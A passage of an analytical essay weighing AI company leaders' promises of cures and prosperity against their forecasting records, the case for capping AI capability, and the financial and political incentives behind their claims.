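The argument for capping AI's abilities assumes that a smarter AI would only work faster. It might also think of ideas that a capped one never would, such as the right drug target for Alzheimer's, in which case the cap would delay a cure. Nobody knows how likely that is, because there is no system far above human ability to compare with today's.

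Altman's larger promises do depend on such systems. On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he predicted an end to the common cold and said AI might design space elevators and nanobots, Sanders reports. He also said there would need to be a limit on how much smarter AI gets than people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and said this was hard for him to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He doesn't think the limit has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too. But while it lasts, it would hold back the models he expects to make the most surprising discoveries.

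### How far the forecasts deserve trust

Whether the promised cures justify a risk to everyone depends partly on how well the people promising them can forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

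His own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about 28 years before that date.

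Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Forecasters were fairly close on several other tests and missed badly on only one, a test of hacking skills, where they predicted 62% and AI scored 82%. So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong for forecasts made a year ahead.

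In Todd's results, company leaders did better than outside experts and superforecasters on the questions that have been settled so far. This counters a common reason for ignoring the leaders, which is that their incentives make their statements weak evidence. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum version of an article Todd wrote in March 2025, made that argument and said people should listen to outside experts and superforecasters instead, citing a survey in which the median superforecaster gave even odds of AGI by 2081.

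But nearly all of those questions were about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A good record of predicting test scores is weak evidence for predictions about how soon a drug will help patients.

Todd's rule can still be applied to medicine. In January 2025 Hassabis expected clinical trials by the end of the year, 11 months away. Allowing up to three times as long gives a range from December 2025 to October 2027, so even with the delay, his forecast could turn out to be no worse than usual for a company leader. The same allowance for the end of disease "within the next decade or so" gives a range from 2035 to 2055. However, Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts, and nobody has a track record of predicting the end of disease.

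### Money and belief

Both companies gain financially when people believe large promises. Altman justifies OpenAI's spending on computing with the hope of prosperity from AI, and Isomorphic has raised billions of dollars before testing a drug in a person. Altman's investments in Retro Biosciences and Helion would also gain if AI speeds up science.

The companies' calls for regulation deserve the same scrutiny. When OpenAI published policy ideas for superintelligence in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called them a real improvement on its earlier, vaguer documents. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that he also pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman is one of the fund's major donors. His support for it is hard to reconcile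 with his proposal to make developers prove their safeguards before going further, unless the fund comes to support such a rule.

The leaders' best reply to the charge that they invented the promise of AGI to raise money is that they believed in its benefits and dangers before there was money in it. Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it on everything else, when few investors took AGI seriously. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

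This is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong about dates. It also doesn't rule out a selection effect. The people who most expect AGI to work are the ones who found AGI companies, and investors give the most money to founders who sound sure. Most of the deadlines are also recent, even though the general hope is old. In April 2025, a month after Isomorphic raised its first $600 million from investors, Hassabis spoke of ending disease within about a decade.
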